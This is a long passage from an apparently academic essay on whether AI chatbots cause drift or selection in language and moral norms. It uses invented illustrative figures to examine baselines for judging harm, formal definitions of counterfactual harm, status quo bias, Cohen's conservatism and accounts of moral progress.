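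A preprint by Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), *Evolutionary forces in language change*, had reported the same six verbs and the same split for "do". It used 16,072 examples of "do" instead of the later 20,729, and its p-values were 0.01 and 0.02 for statements and commands and 0.23 and 0.77 for questions. The p-value for negative questions fell from 0.77 to 0.27 in the later analysis, which shows how unstable a result can be when examples are few. The preprint also used more confident wording, saying that a force acting on English verbs had been "definitively inferred".

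The two versions also define selection differently. In the preprint, selection comes from intrinsic differences between forms, such as one being easier to learn, while in the published article it includes any bias in copying. The published definition suits AI better, since a chatbot can make a word spread for reasons unrelated to the word's merits.

### How to group the years

Verdicts on individual verbs depend heavily on how researchers group the years. Newberry and colleagues gave each verb its own periods, so that each period held about the same number of uses. For "light", the first period ran from 1810 to 1863 and the last from 1994 to 2009. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 groupings in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018). Most groupings still pointed to selection in three to seven verbs, but not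 always the same ones. The result for "sneak" was significant in nearly all the groupings with equal numbers of uses and in none with equal numbers of years.

Wide periods can also hide selection. In the original analysis, "burned" already had 86 per cent of uses in the first period, which left little change to detect. When Karjus and colleagues grouped the same texts by decade, its share rose from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent over the first three decades, which looks much more like strong selection. Grouping can also create false alarms. In simulated series with no selection, the test wrongly detected selection about 5 per cent of the time on ungrouped years and more often on grouped ones.

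The method that Guerrero Montero and colleagues published in 2023 avoids some of these problems. It calculates how probable each observed change would be for given values of $N$ and $s$, including the chance that a form dies out, which the earlier test can't handle. It then compares the best explanation that includes selection with the best one that doesn't. To judge the difference, the researchers generate 1,000 artificial series by drift alone and count how many favour selection as strongly as the real one. Ten verbs came out as the most likely cases of selection, and the results differ a good deal from the earlier ones:

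| Change | p-value in 2017 | Selection in most groupings, 2018 | Among the ten in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighted → lit | 0.003 | yes | yes |
| waked → woke | 0.006 | yes | yes |
| smelt → smelled | 0.0495 | yes | yes |
| sneaked → snuck | 0.015 | yes | no |
| wove → weaved | 0.021 | no | no |
| dived → dove | 0.048 | no | no |
| burnt → burned | 0.24 | no | yes |
| spilt → spilled | 0.47 | no | yes |
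| catched → caught | 0.78 | no | yes |
| leant → leaned | 0.85 | no | yes |

The methods agree better across all 36 verbs than in these rows, with a correlation of 0.63 between the p-values of the old test and the new one. But the new results still vary with the grouping, and Guerrero Montero and colleagues think that some changes are simply hard to classify. These methods are therefore more reliable for showing that many changes in a language are compatible with drift than for determining whether one particular change was drift. "Lit" is one of the most secure cases of selection and has two centuries of data, so a researcher with four years of data on one chatbot phrase should expect to be much less sure.

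The 2023 method can also estimate when selection began or changed. Guerrero Montero and colleagues tested it on Spanish words affected by spelling reforms in the 18th and 19th centuries, and recovered the dates of the reforms fairly accurately without using them as input. In principle, researchers could look for a similar break in late 2022. But the method only works on competing forms with the same meaning, so a study of "delve" would have to track its share against "look into" and "explore". A raw count can rise because people have started talking about different things, which is neither drift nor selection.

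### When many people copy one source

A chatbot could affect drift without favouring any variant. In an invented model, 10,000 learners each adopt one of two equally good conventions, the first of which has a share $p$ in the previous generation. Each learner asks a chatbot with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies a random member of that generation. The chatbot also copies one member at random, but gives the same answer to everyone who asks. It is unbiased because it recommends the first convention with probability $p$.

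The learners are no longer independent, though. Two of them both ask the chatbot with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and then they are certain to get the same answer. The correlation between any two learners is therefore 0.01, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(p') = p(1-p)\left[0.01 + \frac{0.99}{10{,}000}\right] \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{99}$$

Chance now moves the population as much as it would move 99 independent learners. From an even split, the typical change in one generation rises from half a percentage point to five points. Adding learners would barely reduce this fluctuation, because the 0.01 doesn't shrink as the population grows. A population of a billion people who relied on the chatbot to this extent would fluctuate as much as one of 100 independent learners.

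If one convention then died out, the change could be both AI-driven and drift. The swings are about ten times as large as in the causal baseline, in which nobody has a chatbot, so the chatbot helped to cause the loss even though it favoured neither convention. Showing that a change was drift therefore does not clear AI of responsibility for it.

The result depends on how the chatbot chooses. If it made a fresh random choice for every user, in proportion to current usage, it wouldn't increase drift. If it kept its first choice for many generations, it would keep pushing people the same way, which would be selection even if the first choice was an accident. Drift increases when the chatbot gives everyone the same answer but changes that answer unpredictably, perhaps with each new version. Real chatbots probably do some of each. The 10 per cent in the model is not an estimate of how much people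 copy them.

A shared source would also bias the Frequency Increment Test. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, notes that the test is unbiased only if $N$ stays constant and there is no sampling noise. In the invented model, the effective $N$ drops from 10,000 to 99 when the chatbot arrives. For genes, Nishino proposes estimating such changes from other, independent genes. For norms, one could track many unrelated conventions. If chatbots had increased drift, many of these should start to fluctuate more widely at about the same time, in no common direction.

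In the podcast study, by contrast, most of the words that ChatGPT overuses most strongly became more common after its release. Random drift wouldn't favor those words, so this is a case of selection, at least for the group as a whole. Chatbots could also have increased drift in words or customs where they don't consistently favor one option.

Drift is a less natural starting point for moral norms, because people usually have reasons to prefer one moral norm to another. Few people think of keeping a promise and breaking it as two equivalent variants. But the reasons may have only a slight effect on what people copy, and then a shared source can make chance more important than reasons. Suppose a better norm starts with a share $p$ of 10 per cent, and each person who holds it is 1 per cent more likely to be copied. A standard approximation for its chance of eventually taking over is

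$$\frac{1 - e^{-2Nsp}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

With 10,000 independent learners and $s = 0.01$, the better norm is almost certain to take over. With an effective $N$ of 99, it takes over only about one time in five, even if the chatbot shares the slight preference for it. No study has measured anything like this for a real moral norm. The model shows only that a chatbot with no agenda could make it harder for a slightly better norm to spread.

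### Can drift do harm?

"Neutral" in the Wright-Fisher sense describes how a change came about, not whether it is good or bad. Selection can spread a good norm. If people like being asked before a friend posts a photo of them, they may start asking others, and the custom spreads because it is better for people. Selection can also spread cruel jokes because they get more laughs. Selection between "lit" and "lighted" seems to have left nobody better or worse off.

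Drift favours neither good norms nor bad ones, but it tends to eliminate rare ones. If a norm that protects a small group has a share of 10 per cent and nothing favours or opposes it, it has a 90 per cent chance of eventually dying out. An equally rare bad norm has the same chance, so drift does not make things worse on average.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a much larger claim, that drift has already damaged modern civilization. *Our Big Oops* argues that cultures avoid harmful drift if there are many of them and the failing ones soon disappear. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated those that failed. Since then these cultures have merged, first into a few hundred national ones and then into a single world culture led by elites, and peace and wealth have let failing norms survive. Hanson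 thinks the problem affects norms that individuals can't easily change alone, and his main example is low fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become dominant within a few centuries.

Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than geneticists do. He includes random walks away from useful behaviour, predictable returns to natural inclinations such as laziness, and changes that activists campaign for. The last two count as selection here, because something favours the new norm. His argument about chance is plausible, since losses will add up if cultures lose useful norms by accident and nothing brings those norms back. But he supports it with a list of worrying trends, including fertility, mental illness and over-regulation, and doesn't test whether chance produced any of them. The disagreements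 over English verbs are a reason to hesitate before diagnosing drift from a trend alone.

A critical post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, accepts that losing technology and liberalism would be bad, but asks why the theory of cultural evolution is needed to say so. One could simply point out that fertility is falling and illiberal groups are growing. Hanson could answer that the theory explains why such losses go uncorrected. If the explanation is right, that would be a good answer, but it wouldn't show that the lost norms were worth keeping.

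Hanson judges a norm by whether it is adaptive, meaning roughly that it helps the people who hold it to last and multiply. Anyone who wants their descendants to carry on their projects has a reason to care about this, since "maladaptive lineages go away". But an adaptive norm can be a bad one. Hanson suggests that as people give up the norms of farming societies, they get more democracy and leisure, less war and dominance, and fewer children. Someone could reasonably count the fall in fertility as harm and the decline of war as progress, even if both came from the same drift.

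## Compared with what should the change be judged?

People who agree that a norm is worth having can still disagree about whether a change in it did harm, because they judge the change against different baselines. Suppose surveys in a country ask whether it is wrong to pass on a friend's secret. Before chatbots, 60 per cent of people said yes. A few years later, with one company's chatbot in wide use, 54 per cent say yes. Without AI, the figure would have been 50 per cent. It would have been 57 per cent if a rival company's chatbot had become popular instead, and 62 per cent with the best feasible chatbot.

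| Evaluative baseline | Share under it | Actual share (54%) by comparison | If the norm is good | If the norm is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The norms held before | 60% | −6 points | loss | gain |
| The path without AI | 50% | +4 points | gain | loss |
| The path with the rival's system | 57% | −3 points | loss | gain |
| The best feasible design | 62% | −8 points | loss | gain |
| What people are entitled to | no survey can say | depends on the entitlement | | |

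A newspaper could correctly report that support for the norm had fallen six points since chatbots arrived, and the company could also be right that support would have fallen ten points without its chatbot.

The last two columns depend on a moral standard, which has to be chosen separately from the baseline. If people in this country mostly invoke the norm to stop talk of violence in families, fewer people holding it may be an improvement, in which case every sign reverses. Someone who takes that view would also no longer consider the 62 per cent design the best one. She would prefer a chatbot that brought the share below 54 per cent, and the actual chatbot would again be a loss compared with that one.

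Nobody has such figures for a real moral norm. The podcast study has estimates for words like "delve", but a change in their use is a gain or a loss only if it leaves someone better or worse off.

### What speaks for each baseline

The change can be compared with the norms people held before it, which researchers may have measured and which people relied on when making decisions. A woman who told a friend about her miscarriage when most people thought such things should stay private took a bigger risk than she knew. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a similar view of harm, on which an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. People who confide in friends have lost something, but on the figures above, AI seems to have slowed that loss rather than caused it. The comparison also needs a starting date. If the share was 45 per cent in 1950, today's 54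 per cent is a gain since then but a loss since chatbots arrived.

The path that moral norms would have taken without AI is the natural comparison for deciding how much credit or blame AI as a whole deserves. But that path is hard to estimate, and it sets a low standard when other influences are already weakening a good norm, because a chatbot then gets credit for weakening the norm more slowly. No single company could have brought about a world without AI, although a government considering a ban might have to think about one.

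A school choosing between two chatbots should compare them with each other. The same comparison tests a common excuse, that if one company had not released its product, another would have released something as bad. Here the excuse fails, because the rival's system would have done better by three points. But this standard gets weaker as rival products get worse. If two companies sell chatbots that would each bring the share to 54 per cent, each can point to the other and conclude that it did no harm.

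Comparison with the best feasible design is more useful to engineers and regulators, because they control design. But by definition no actual system can beat that design, so nearly every product will fall somewhat short of it. People will also disagree about what counts as feasible. The 62 per cent chatbot, for example, might cost ten times as much to run, or might lecture users about loyalty so often that they switch to another chatbot.

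A moralised baseline starts from what people owe one another. If a friend has promised to keep a secret, the person who confided in him is normally entitled to have it kept, whatever surveys show. If everyone who confides has that claim, 54 per cent is too low, and so are 50, 60 and 62. Entitlements can also count against secrecy. For example, a tenant may be entitled to know that her flatmate has been stealing from her. This baseline doesn't treat a bad past or a bad competitor as acceptable. Its weakness is that people who disagree about the norm will usually disagree about the entitlement too, and anyone who dislikes a change can claim to have been entitled to whatever it took away.

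### Worse off than otherwise

Most philosophical work on harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes it as one of the two most prominent accounts. Carlson, who rejects the account, says in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that it is probably the most widely held view.

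On this account, whether the right comparison is the path without AI depends on which event we are judging. If the event is the arrival of AI, the comparison is with 50 per cent, and people who confide in friends are on the whole better off. If it is one company's release of its chatbot, the comparison is with 57 per cent, because the rival would probably have won the same customers, and people who confide in friends are worse off. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different events, but readers can't tell from a headline such as "AI harms friendship" which event is meant.

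The first hard case for the account is preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) retells an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which few people would accept.

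The same thing could happen with secrets. Dana asks a chatbot whether she may tell her colleagues about Mia's divorce. It tells her that friends share this sort of news all the time, and she goes ahead. If she hadn't asked that chatbot, she would have asked a rival company's chatbot, which would have said the same. On the comparative account, the first chatbot's answer did Mia no harm, and if both companies' chatbots answer this way, neither company harms her.

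Beckers and colleagues avoid this result with a more careful definition of causation. To test whether one event caused another, they change the suspected cause and can hold some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the rival's chatbot did not advise Dana. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first chatbot's answer, Mia's divorce stays private.

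Other philosophers change the comparison instead. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, would limit it to alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. Derek Parfit suggested, and Neil Feit has defended, the idea that several events can harm someone together. To identify them, we look for the smallest group of events such that she would have been better off if none of them had occurred. This idea seems attractive in the case of Dana's two possible advisers, since a regulator could set rules for both companies at once. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* objects that the idea rests on a mistake about the relevant comparison, and that anyone who accepts it must stop seeing harm as making a difference for the worse.

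The comparative account's other hard case is failing to benefit someone. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account counts Batman's decision as a harm, which seems wrong. Using the best feasible design as the baseline raises the same problem. If the company could have built the 62 per cent chatbot but released the 54 per cent one, it is unclear whether it harmed the people whose secrets would otherwise have been safe or only failed to benefit them.

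Beckers and colleagues think a change should be judged against what people can reasonably expect. Robin has no claim to golf clubs unless he has been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season. On their view, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where his income depends on tips and customers nearly always leave one, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. This seems right in these cases, but it runs into difficulty when a norm itself changes. What Mia can reasonably expect depends partly on how many people think secrets should be kept. As fewer people think so, she has less reason to expect discretion, and the standard for judging the change drops too. Anyone who relies on expectations therefore has to say whether they mean those people had before the change or those they have now.

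### Does the context fix the comparison?

Alastair Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from these difficulties. In *Morality by Degrees*, as Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* summarises it, he holds that the correct account of harm supports only comparative statements, such as that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another. When people say simply that an act harmed someone, the context has to supply the alternative. In a parliamentary debate about banning chatbots, the alternative is presumably a country without them, and the company's chatbot is four points ahead, but it is three points behind when a school is choosing a supplier and the alternative is the rival's chatbot.

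Eggleston rejects this and defends the idea that some acts simply harm people. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, objects instead that it is difficult to specify the context and the appropriate alternative. He prefers to state the contrast openly, without claiming that any one alternative is the appropriate one. Norcross's reply, *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, calls the two positions quite close. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, also makes room for context, arguing that the account's comparisons depend on it in the same way as other claims about what would have happened.

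Sinnott-Armstrong's point applies strongly to norm shifts, because the readers of a news report about AI and morals don't share a context. One reader compares the change with the past and another with a ban. Saying "54 per cent instead of 57" avoids the confusion and is enough for a school or regulator choosing between systems, but a court deciding whether a company must pay compensation for harm needs more. Carlson argues that the comparative account cannot explain why harm matters morally, and that appeals to context or contrast don't help. Someone still has to argue that a particular comparison should settle what the company owes.

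### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have met the same problem, because an AI system that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition that a machine can apply. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the comparative account and add a default action, which serves as the comparison. For the harm done by a medicine, the default might be a placebo. For a negligent medical decision, it might be standard clinical practice. If $U$ measures how well off a person is, the expected harm $h$ and benefit $b$ of an action are

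$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{default}}\}\big].$$

Each formula counts only the cases in which the person ends up worse off, or only those in which she ends up better off. The ordinary difference in average outcomes is what remains when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{default}}] = b - h$$

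Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so the survival rate is the same. The first treatment kills nobody, but half of those killed by the second, a tenth of all patients, would have recovered without treatment.

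A survey of norms can hide the same difference. Suppose 100 people each tell a friend a secret, and the friends keep it only if they think passing it on would be wrong. Without AI, 50 secrets are kept, compared with 54 when the friends use the chatbot. The chatbot may have persuaded four friends to keep quiet and had no effect on the others, or it may have persuaded ten to keep quiet and six to talk. The share is the same in both cases, but in the second, six people's secrets came out because of the chatbot. If the default is what would have happened without AI, and a kept secret counts as 1 and a told secret as 0, the expected harm per person is zero in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

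How much this matters depends on how much worse it is to harm someone than to withhold a benefit of the same size. Richens and colleagues let the user of their method choose a number $\lambda$ for this and score each action by its expected utility minus $\lambda h$. With $\lambda = 0$, both versions of the chatbot score 0.54, and the path without AI scores 0.50. With $\lambda = 1$, the version that persuaded six friends to talk drops to 0.48, so the path without AI would be preferable even though this version keeps more secrets safe overall. The path without AI ranks above this version whenever $\lambda$ is greater than two thirds. A survey of what share of people hold a norm can't distinguish the two versions. A researcher would also need to know how the chatbot affected different people, which, as Richens and colleagues stress, outcome statistics alone can't reveal.

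The choice of default matters as much here as in the informal account. If the default is the rival's chatbot, which keeps 57 secrets safe, then $b - h$ is −0.03, so the expected harm is at least 0.03 no matter how the individual cases turned out.

Beckers and colleagues object to using an action as the default. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to it. The natural default action is the one the doctor took. Judged against that default, she did no harm, though the drug clearly left the patient worse off. The objection also applies to AI. If the default is to release a chatbot that meets the industry's usual standard, a company that does so can't count as doing harm, however low the standard is.

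Their own definition uses a default utility, a level of well-being rather than an action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left her even worse off.

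We can apply this to the people who confide in friends by treating them as a group and using the share of people who hold the norm as a crude measure of how well they fare. Suppose the default level is 60 per cent, the share before chatbots. The actual share of 54 per cent is lower, so the first condition holds. If the company could only release its chatbot or not, and the share would have fallen to 50 per cent without it, the release did not cause a worse outcome and there was no harm. If the company could also have built the 62 per cent chatbot, the second condition holds and the harm is strict. But if the default level is 50 per cent, the first condition fails, and releasing the inferior chatbot only failed to benefit anyone.

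The definition therefore separates two questions that the list of baselines combines: what people could expect or claim, which sets the default level, and what the company could have done instead. Separating them is useful for the moralised baseline. Every time someone breaks a promise to keep a secret, somebody may get less than they were entitled to, but if no available design would have kept more secrets safe, the company has not harmed anyone by failing to do so. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about an operation that can only give a patient temporary relief. She is entitled to hope for full health, but a successful operation doesn't harm her.

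Their main example also shows that the figures 60, 54 and 50 can describe two different situations. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured him more severely. If we hold fixed that he never hit the other car, the steering caused an injury he would not otherwise have had, so it harmed him, but not strictly. Similarly, a chatbot might have replaced gossip forums that would have pulled the norm down to 50 per cent, and itself pulled the norm down to 54. Or it might only have slowed a decline it did not cause, in which case it did no harm. Bob also claims that he could have swerved and escaped injury if the car had alerted him. If that was a real option, the harm was strict. The company and its critics would probably have much the same argument about whether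 the 62 per cent design was a real option.

Neither definition specifies a default. Richens and colleagues recommend choosing one to suit the purpose, as with the placebo. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing, and they see an advantage in people who disagree about harm being able to trace their disagreement to the default. For norm shifts, a default level seems better, because people can use it to criticise a whole industry's usual practice. But whichever default one chooses, it is still worth counting gains and losses separately, as Richens and colleagues do.

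### Is the status quo special?

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old formula with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers were angry about losing the old drink. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses the case to introduce status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the existing one. Most people's first thought about the secrets is that the norm has fallen from 60 per cent, so we should ask whether they have a reason to use that figure as the baseline.

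In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a check for anyone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. If she thinks that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, she should explain why the present value can't be improved. Their example is human intelligence. People who oppose raising it by technology usually oppose lowering it too, so they seem committed to the view that its current level is the best, or at least better than any nearby level. Bostrom and Ord reason, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, that very few of the values a quantity could take are local optima, so it would be surprising if the actual value were one of them.

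Suppose someone regrets the fall from 60 to 54 per cent. If she would welcome a rise to 66, she passes the test, but 60 per cent was never her standard. She thinks more people should keep secrets, and she had reason to complain before the first chatbot. If she would regret the rise too, she might explain that in a country where nearly everyone keeps secrets, people stay silent about a friend's plan to kill himself. That is a good reason to think the best level is below 100 per cent, but it doesn't show that the best level is the one the country happened to have when chatbots arrived.

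Nebel lists other explanations that can pass the test, including transition costs and uncertainty. There are transition costs here because people confided in their friends when discretion was more common, and they can't take those secrets back. But this problem fades as people learn to be more careful about whom they tell, so it is a reason to change slowly rather than to keep the share at 60 per cent forever. Uncertainty is a reason for caution about large changes in either direction, since nobody knows what friendship would be like if hardly anyone kept secrets, or if everyone did.

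The test also applies to people who favour the path without AI. Someone who objects to a chatbot that moves the share from 50 to 54, and would object equally if it moved the share to 46, has to explain why 50 is better than either. In this example, the 50 results from television, social media and whatever else was changing people's minds. The objector could answer that 50 isn't the best level, but that companies have no right to move it. That may be a good answer, but it is an objection to how the norm changes and doesn't settle which level is better.

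The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that keeping to the status quo is not neutral. Bennett describes his argument in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a critical review of Sunstein's *The Partial Constitution*. Under what Sunstein calls status quo neutrality, the state counts as neutral when it respects what people now have, including their property, income and preferences, and as partisan when it departs from this. Sunstein replies that the law helped to create those holdings and preferences, so leaving them alone is also a choice and needs reasons just as a change does.

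Sunstein's historical example is the period between 1905 and 1937, when the US Supreme Court struck down laws on minimum wages and maximum working hours. On his reading, the Court treated the existing common law of property and contract as a natural starting point and the new laws as interference. David Bernstein examined this history in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. Sunstein responded in *Reply Lochnering* (2003), where he conceded that his original article was not a work of legal history but still thought the Court's view of the state's powers was closely connected to its use of common law baselines. The argument about neutrality doesn't depend on who is right about the judges.

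By Sunstein's reasoning, a chatbot company takes a side on secrets even if it only trains its system to reflect what most people thought before chatbots. A chatbot that advises discretion because 60 per cent of people once favoured it helps people who confide secrets and works against those who would have wanted to know them. The company may have good reasons for this, but the fact that most people used to favour discretion is not one of them. The old figure also may not show what people believed in. Sunstein (1996) argues in *Social Norms and Social Roles* that existing social states often rest on norms that people have little allegiance to, and can change quickly once somebody exploits this.

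Bennett mainly objects that Sunstein never explains what counts as a good enough reason. He also points out that Sunstein defends private property because it protects stable expectations, which sounds like respect for the status quo. Both criticisms seem fair, and the second suggests a compromise. Existing arrangements can deserve some protection because people rely on them, and reliance is a reason of the kind Sunstein asks for. It is a stronger reason to protect Mia, who has already told Dana about her divorce, than to protect a norm that nobody has yet relied on.

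### The case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives more weight to the existing state of affairs. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He argues that besides valuing a thing for the amount or type of value in it, a person can value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. He adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given. The bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, so a large enough improvement can outweigh it.

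Cohen's view matters when something better replaces a norm. If discretion is good and nothing replaces it, everyone can agree, without relying on his view, that a fall from 60 to 54 per cent is a loss. But suppose chatbots encouraged friends to tell one another about each other's troubles, so that more people got help and most people were slightly better off. Someone who only adds up benefits would approve. Cohen could say that the loss of a valuable practice counted against the change, even though the replacement was better. He could say so without failing the reversal test, because he doesn't claim that the old practice was the best possible one. Nebel similarly argues that status quo bias can be fully rational when a deeper reason supports it, and that the value of an existing thing is a reason that would vanish if the thing did not already exist.

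Cohen's view doesn't protect bad norms such as footbinding, which existed but wasn't valuable, so a conservative of this kind must judge a norm before defending it. Unlike the other arguments, the view also favours 60 per cent over both 50 and 62. If the norm was declining anyway, Cohen's conservative should welcome a chatbot that saved four points of it, but has no special reason to want the two points the best design would have added.

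It is less clear that Cohen's reasons apply to norms. Two sisters who have kept each other's secrets since childhood may value that understanding as the particular thing it is. The share of a country's population who disapprove of gossip is hardly a particular thing in that sense, and few people have a special relation to it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three possible grounds for preserving valuable things. He prefers object-affecting conservatism, which, as the name suggests, concerns what happens to the object itself, and so fits a painting better than a survey result.

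Others explain the conservative intuition in ways that would transfer to norms more easily. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can account for many of Cohen's cases if they count features such as historical significance as valuable in themselves. A long-standing custom of discretion could have such value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to things that are part of our lives and that losing them is painful, so we have a reason to prefer them to things that nobody is attached to. People can be attached to the way their friends treat them. But Quigley finds that people also become attached to things of fairly neutral value, so this reason would protect a familiar turn of phrase as well as a moral norm, and it would carry little weight with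 people who grew up after the change.

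## What makes a change in moral norms progress, and by whose standards?

An evaluative baseline gives us something to compare a norm shift with, but someone still has to decide whether the new norm is better. Suppose 60 per cent of parents in one country think it is acceptable to slap a disobedient child, and many of them start asking a chatbot how to deal with tantrums. Ten years later the figure is 35 per cent, and a parent who slaps a child in a supermarket can expect hostile looks. Suppose also that the chatbot caused the whole fall and that children are better off for it.

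Most people would call it an improvement if parents who used a chatbot stopped slapping their children. Whether it is also moral progress may depend on why they stopped. Perhaps the chatbot asked them how a slap feels to a child, and they concluded that a child has the same claim not to be hit as an adult. Perhaps it only taught them ways to calm toddlers faster than slapping does. Or perhaps they heard a rumour that the chatbot reports violent parents to the police, and stopped out of fear.

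Philosophers have rarely applied their accounts of moral progress to AI-driven changes in norms. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, calls the effect of AI on the moral progress of whole societies an underexplored topic. We therefore have to work out what the main accounts imply about these changes.

### Better results and better motives

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell start from the idea of a moral improvement, a change that makes a state of affairs fit valid moral norms or sound moral values better than before. For moral progress in the fullest sense, the change must also result from or improve people's moral powers, which include having moral concepts, following moral arguments, caring about consistency and acting from moral motives. Buchanan and Powell also accept a weaker sense, in which self-interest can drive the change. They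 reject only the view that every welcome change counts. If a natural change in the environment wiped out a deadly disease, that would be very good news, but it would be strange to call it moral progress.

One of their examples is the edict of 212 CE, in which the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to all free men under Roman rule. Some historians think he wanted more taxes, more soldiers and less unrest. If so, the edict was progress only in the weaker sense. By the same reasoning, parents who stopped hitting their children because they came to recognise a child's claim not to be hit made progress in the fullest sense, while those who stopped because they learned tricks for managing them or feared the police probably made progress only in the weaker sense.

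That verdict can change later. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker have suggested that strong states and growing trade mainly gave people self-interested reasons to be peaceful. If they are right, the early fall was an improvement but not full moral progress. Yet many people now seem to refrain from killing because they think it is wrong, and they apply the rule to strangers too, so Buchanan and Powell count the longer change as moral progress. The children of the frightened parents might likewise grow up thinking that nobody should hit a child, a change that a ten-year study would miss.

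Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, agrees that Buchanan and Powell's distinction picks out a real difference but denies that it marks the boundary of moral progress. His wide notion of progress includes welcome social changes that human cooperation and knowledge bring about. When institutions reliably make people behave better, he considers this a textbook case of progress, even if the motives were mixed. He also doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds in practice. An American's chance of dying by lightning has fallen thirty-seven-fold since the start of the twentieth century. This took cities, weather forecasts, education and medicine, but it didn't require anyone to become kinder. He complains that Buchanan and Powell never explain why their distinction matters.

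Even someone who cares only about results should want to know why parents stopped slapping their children. Parents who stopped because a rumour frightened them may well start again once they learn it was false, and parents who rely on tricks instead may slap when the tricks fail. Parents who think slapping is wrong would still have a reason not to do it in either case. Motives therefore matter as a guide to future conduct. This is perhaps less than Buchanan and Powell want, though they say that the choice between the full and weaker senses of moral progress makes little difference to most of their book.

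### Problems, types and agency

Philip Kitcher thinks people developed morality over thousands of years to deal with the problems of living together. In his view, societies make moral progress by solving these problems rather than by moving towards an ideal. He would judge a proposed change by whether it would win support in a conversation among everyone affected, if they were well informed and cared about each other's situation.

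The tricks do well by this standard, because they met both the parents' need to calm their children and the children's need not to be hurt. The rumour helped the children but created a new problem, because frightened parents may stop asking anyone for help. It is harder to settle what counts as a problem. A strict father might say that the problem was disobedience and that the chatbot has made it worse. In Kitcher's conversation, hearing the child's side is supposed to correct him. But a toddler can't take part, so someone has to speak for her, and people will disagree about what to say on her behalf.

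Sauer prefers a list of types of moral progress to a single test. His list includes gains in well-being, equality, liberty and autonomy, as well as fewer bad norms, more good ones, better compliance with norms, and better moral knowledge. It also includes changes in whose interests count, which can mean contracting the circle of moral concern as well as expanding it. Buchanan and Powell give a similar list of ten types and explain why a smaller circle can be progress. If people stop treating a sacred object as though it had interests, they no longer have to sacrifice human or animal interests to it.

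We can use a list to record gains and losses side by side. The rumour improved children's well-being but reduced the liberty of parents who now watch what they type. But a list doesn't give us a way to add up the gains and losses, and Buchanan and Powell think that in some cases nobody can. They therefore treat each item on their list as a local judgment about one change, which doesn't imply that the world as a whole has become morally better.

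Federico Bina traces such lists to a single value, agency and autonomy, which is roughly people's ability to act and decide for themselves. He holds that equality and well-being are valuable because, and only when, they increase agency. He also asks whether people exercised agency in bringing a change about. He intends the answer to show how valuable and stable an instance of progress is, and he doesn't draw a sharp line between moral progress and merely welcome change.

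Children who no longer fear a slap are freer to try things and to answer back, so on Bina's account the result is good however it came about. The persuaded parents also exercised more agency than the frightened ones, which makes theirs the better case of progress. This fits most people's intuitions, but the claim that well-being matters only when it increases agency seems too strong. If the chatbot also persuaded carers to handle people with advanced dementia more gently, that would be a clear improvement even if none of those people became more able to make their own decisions.

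### Progress without moral facts

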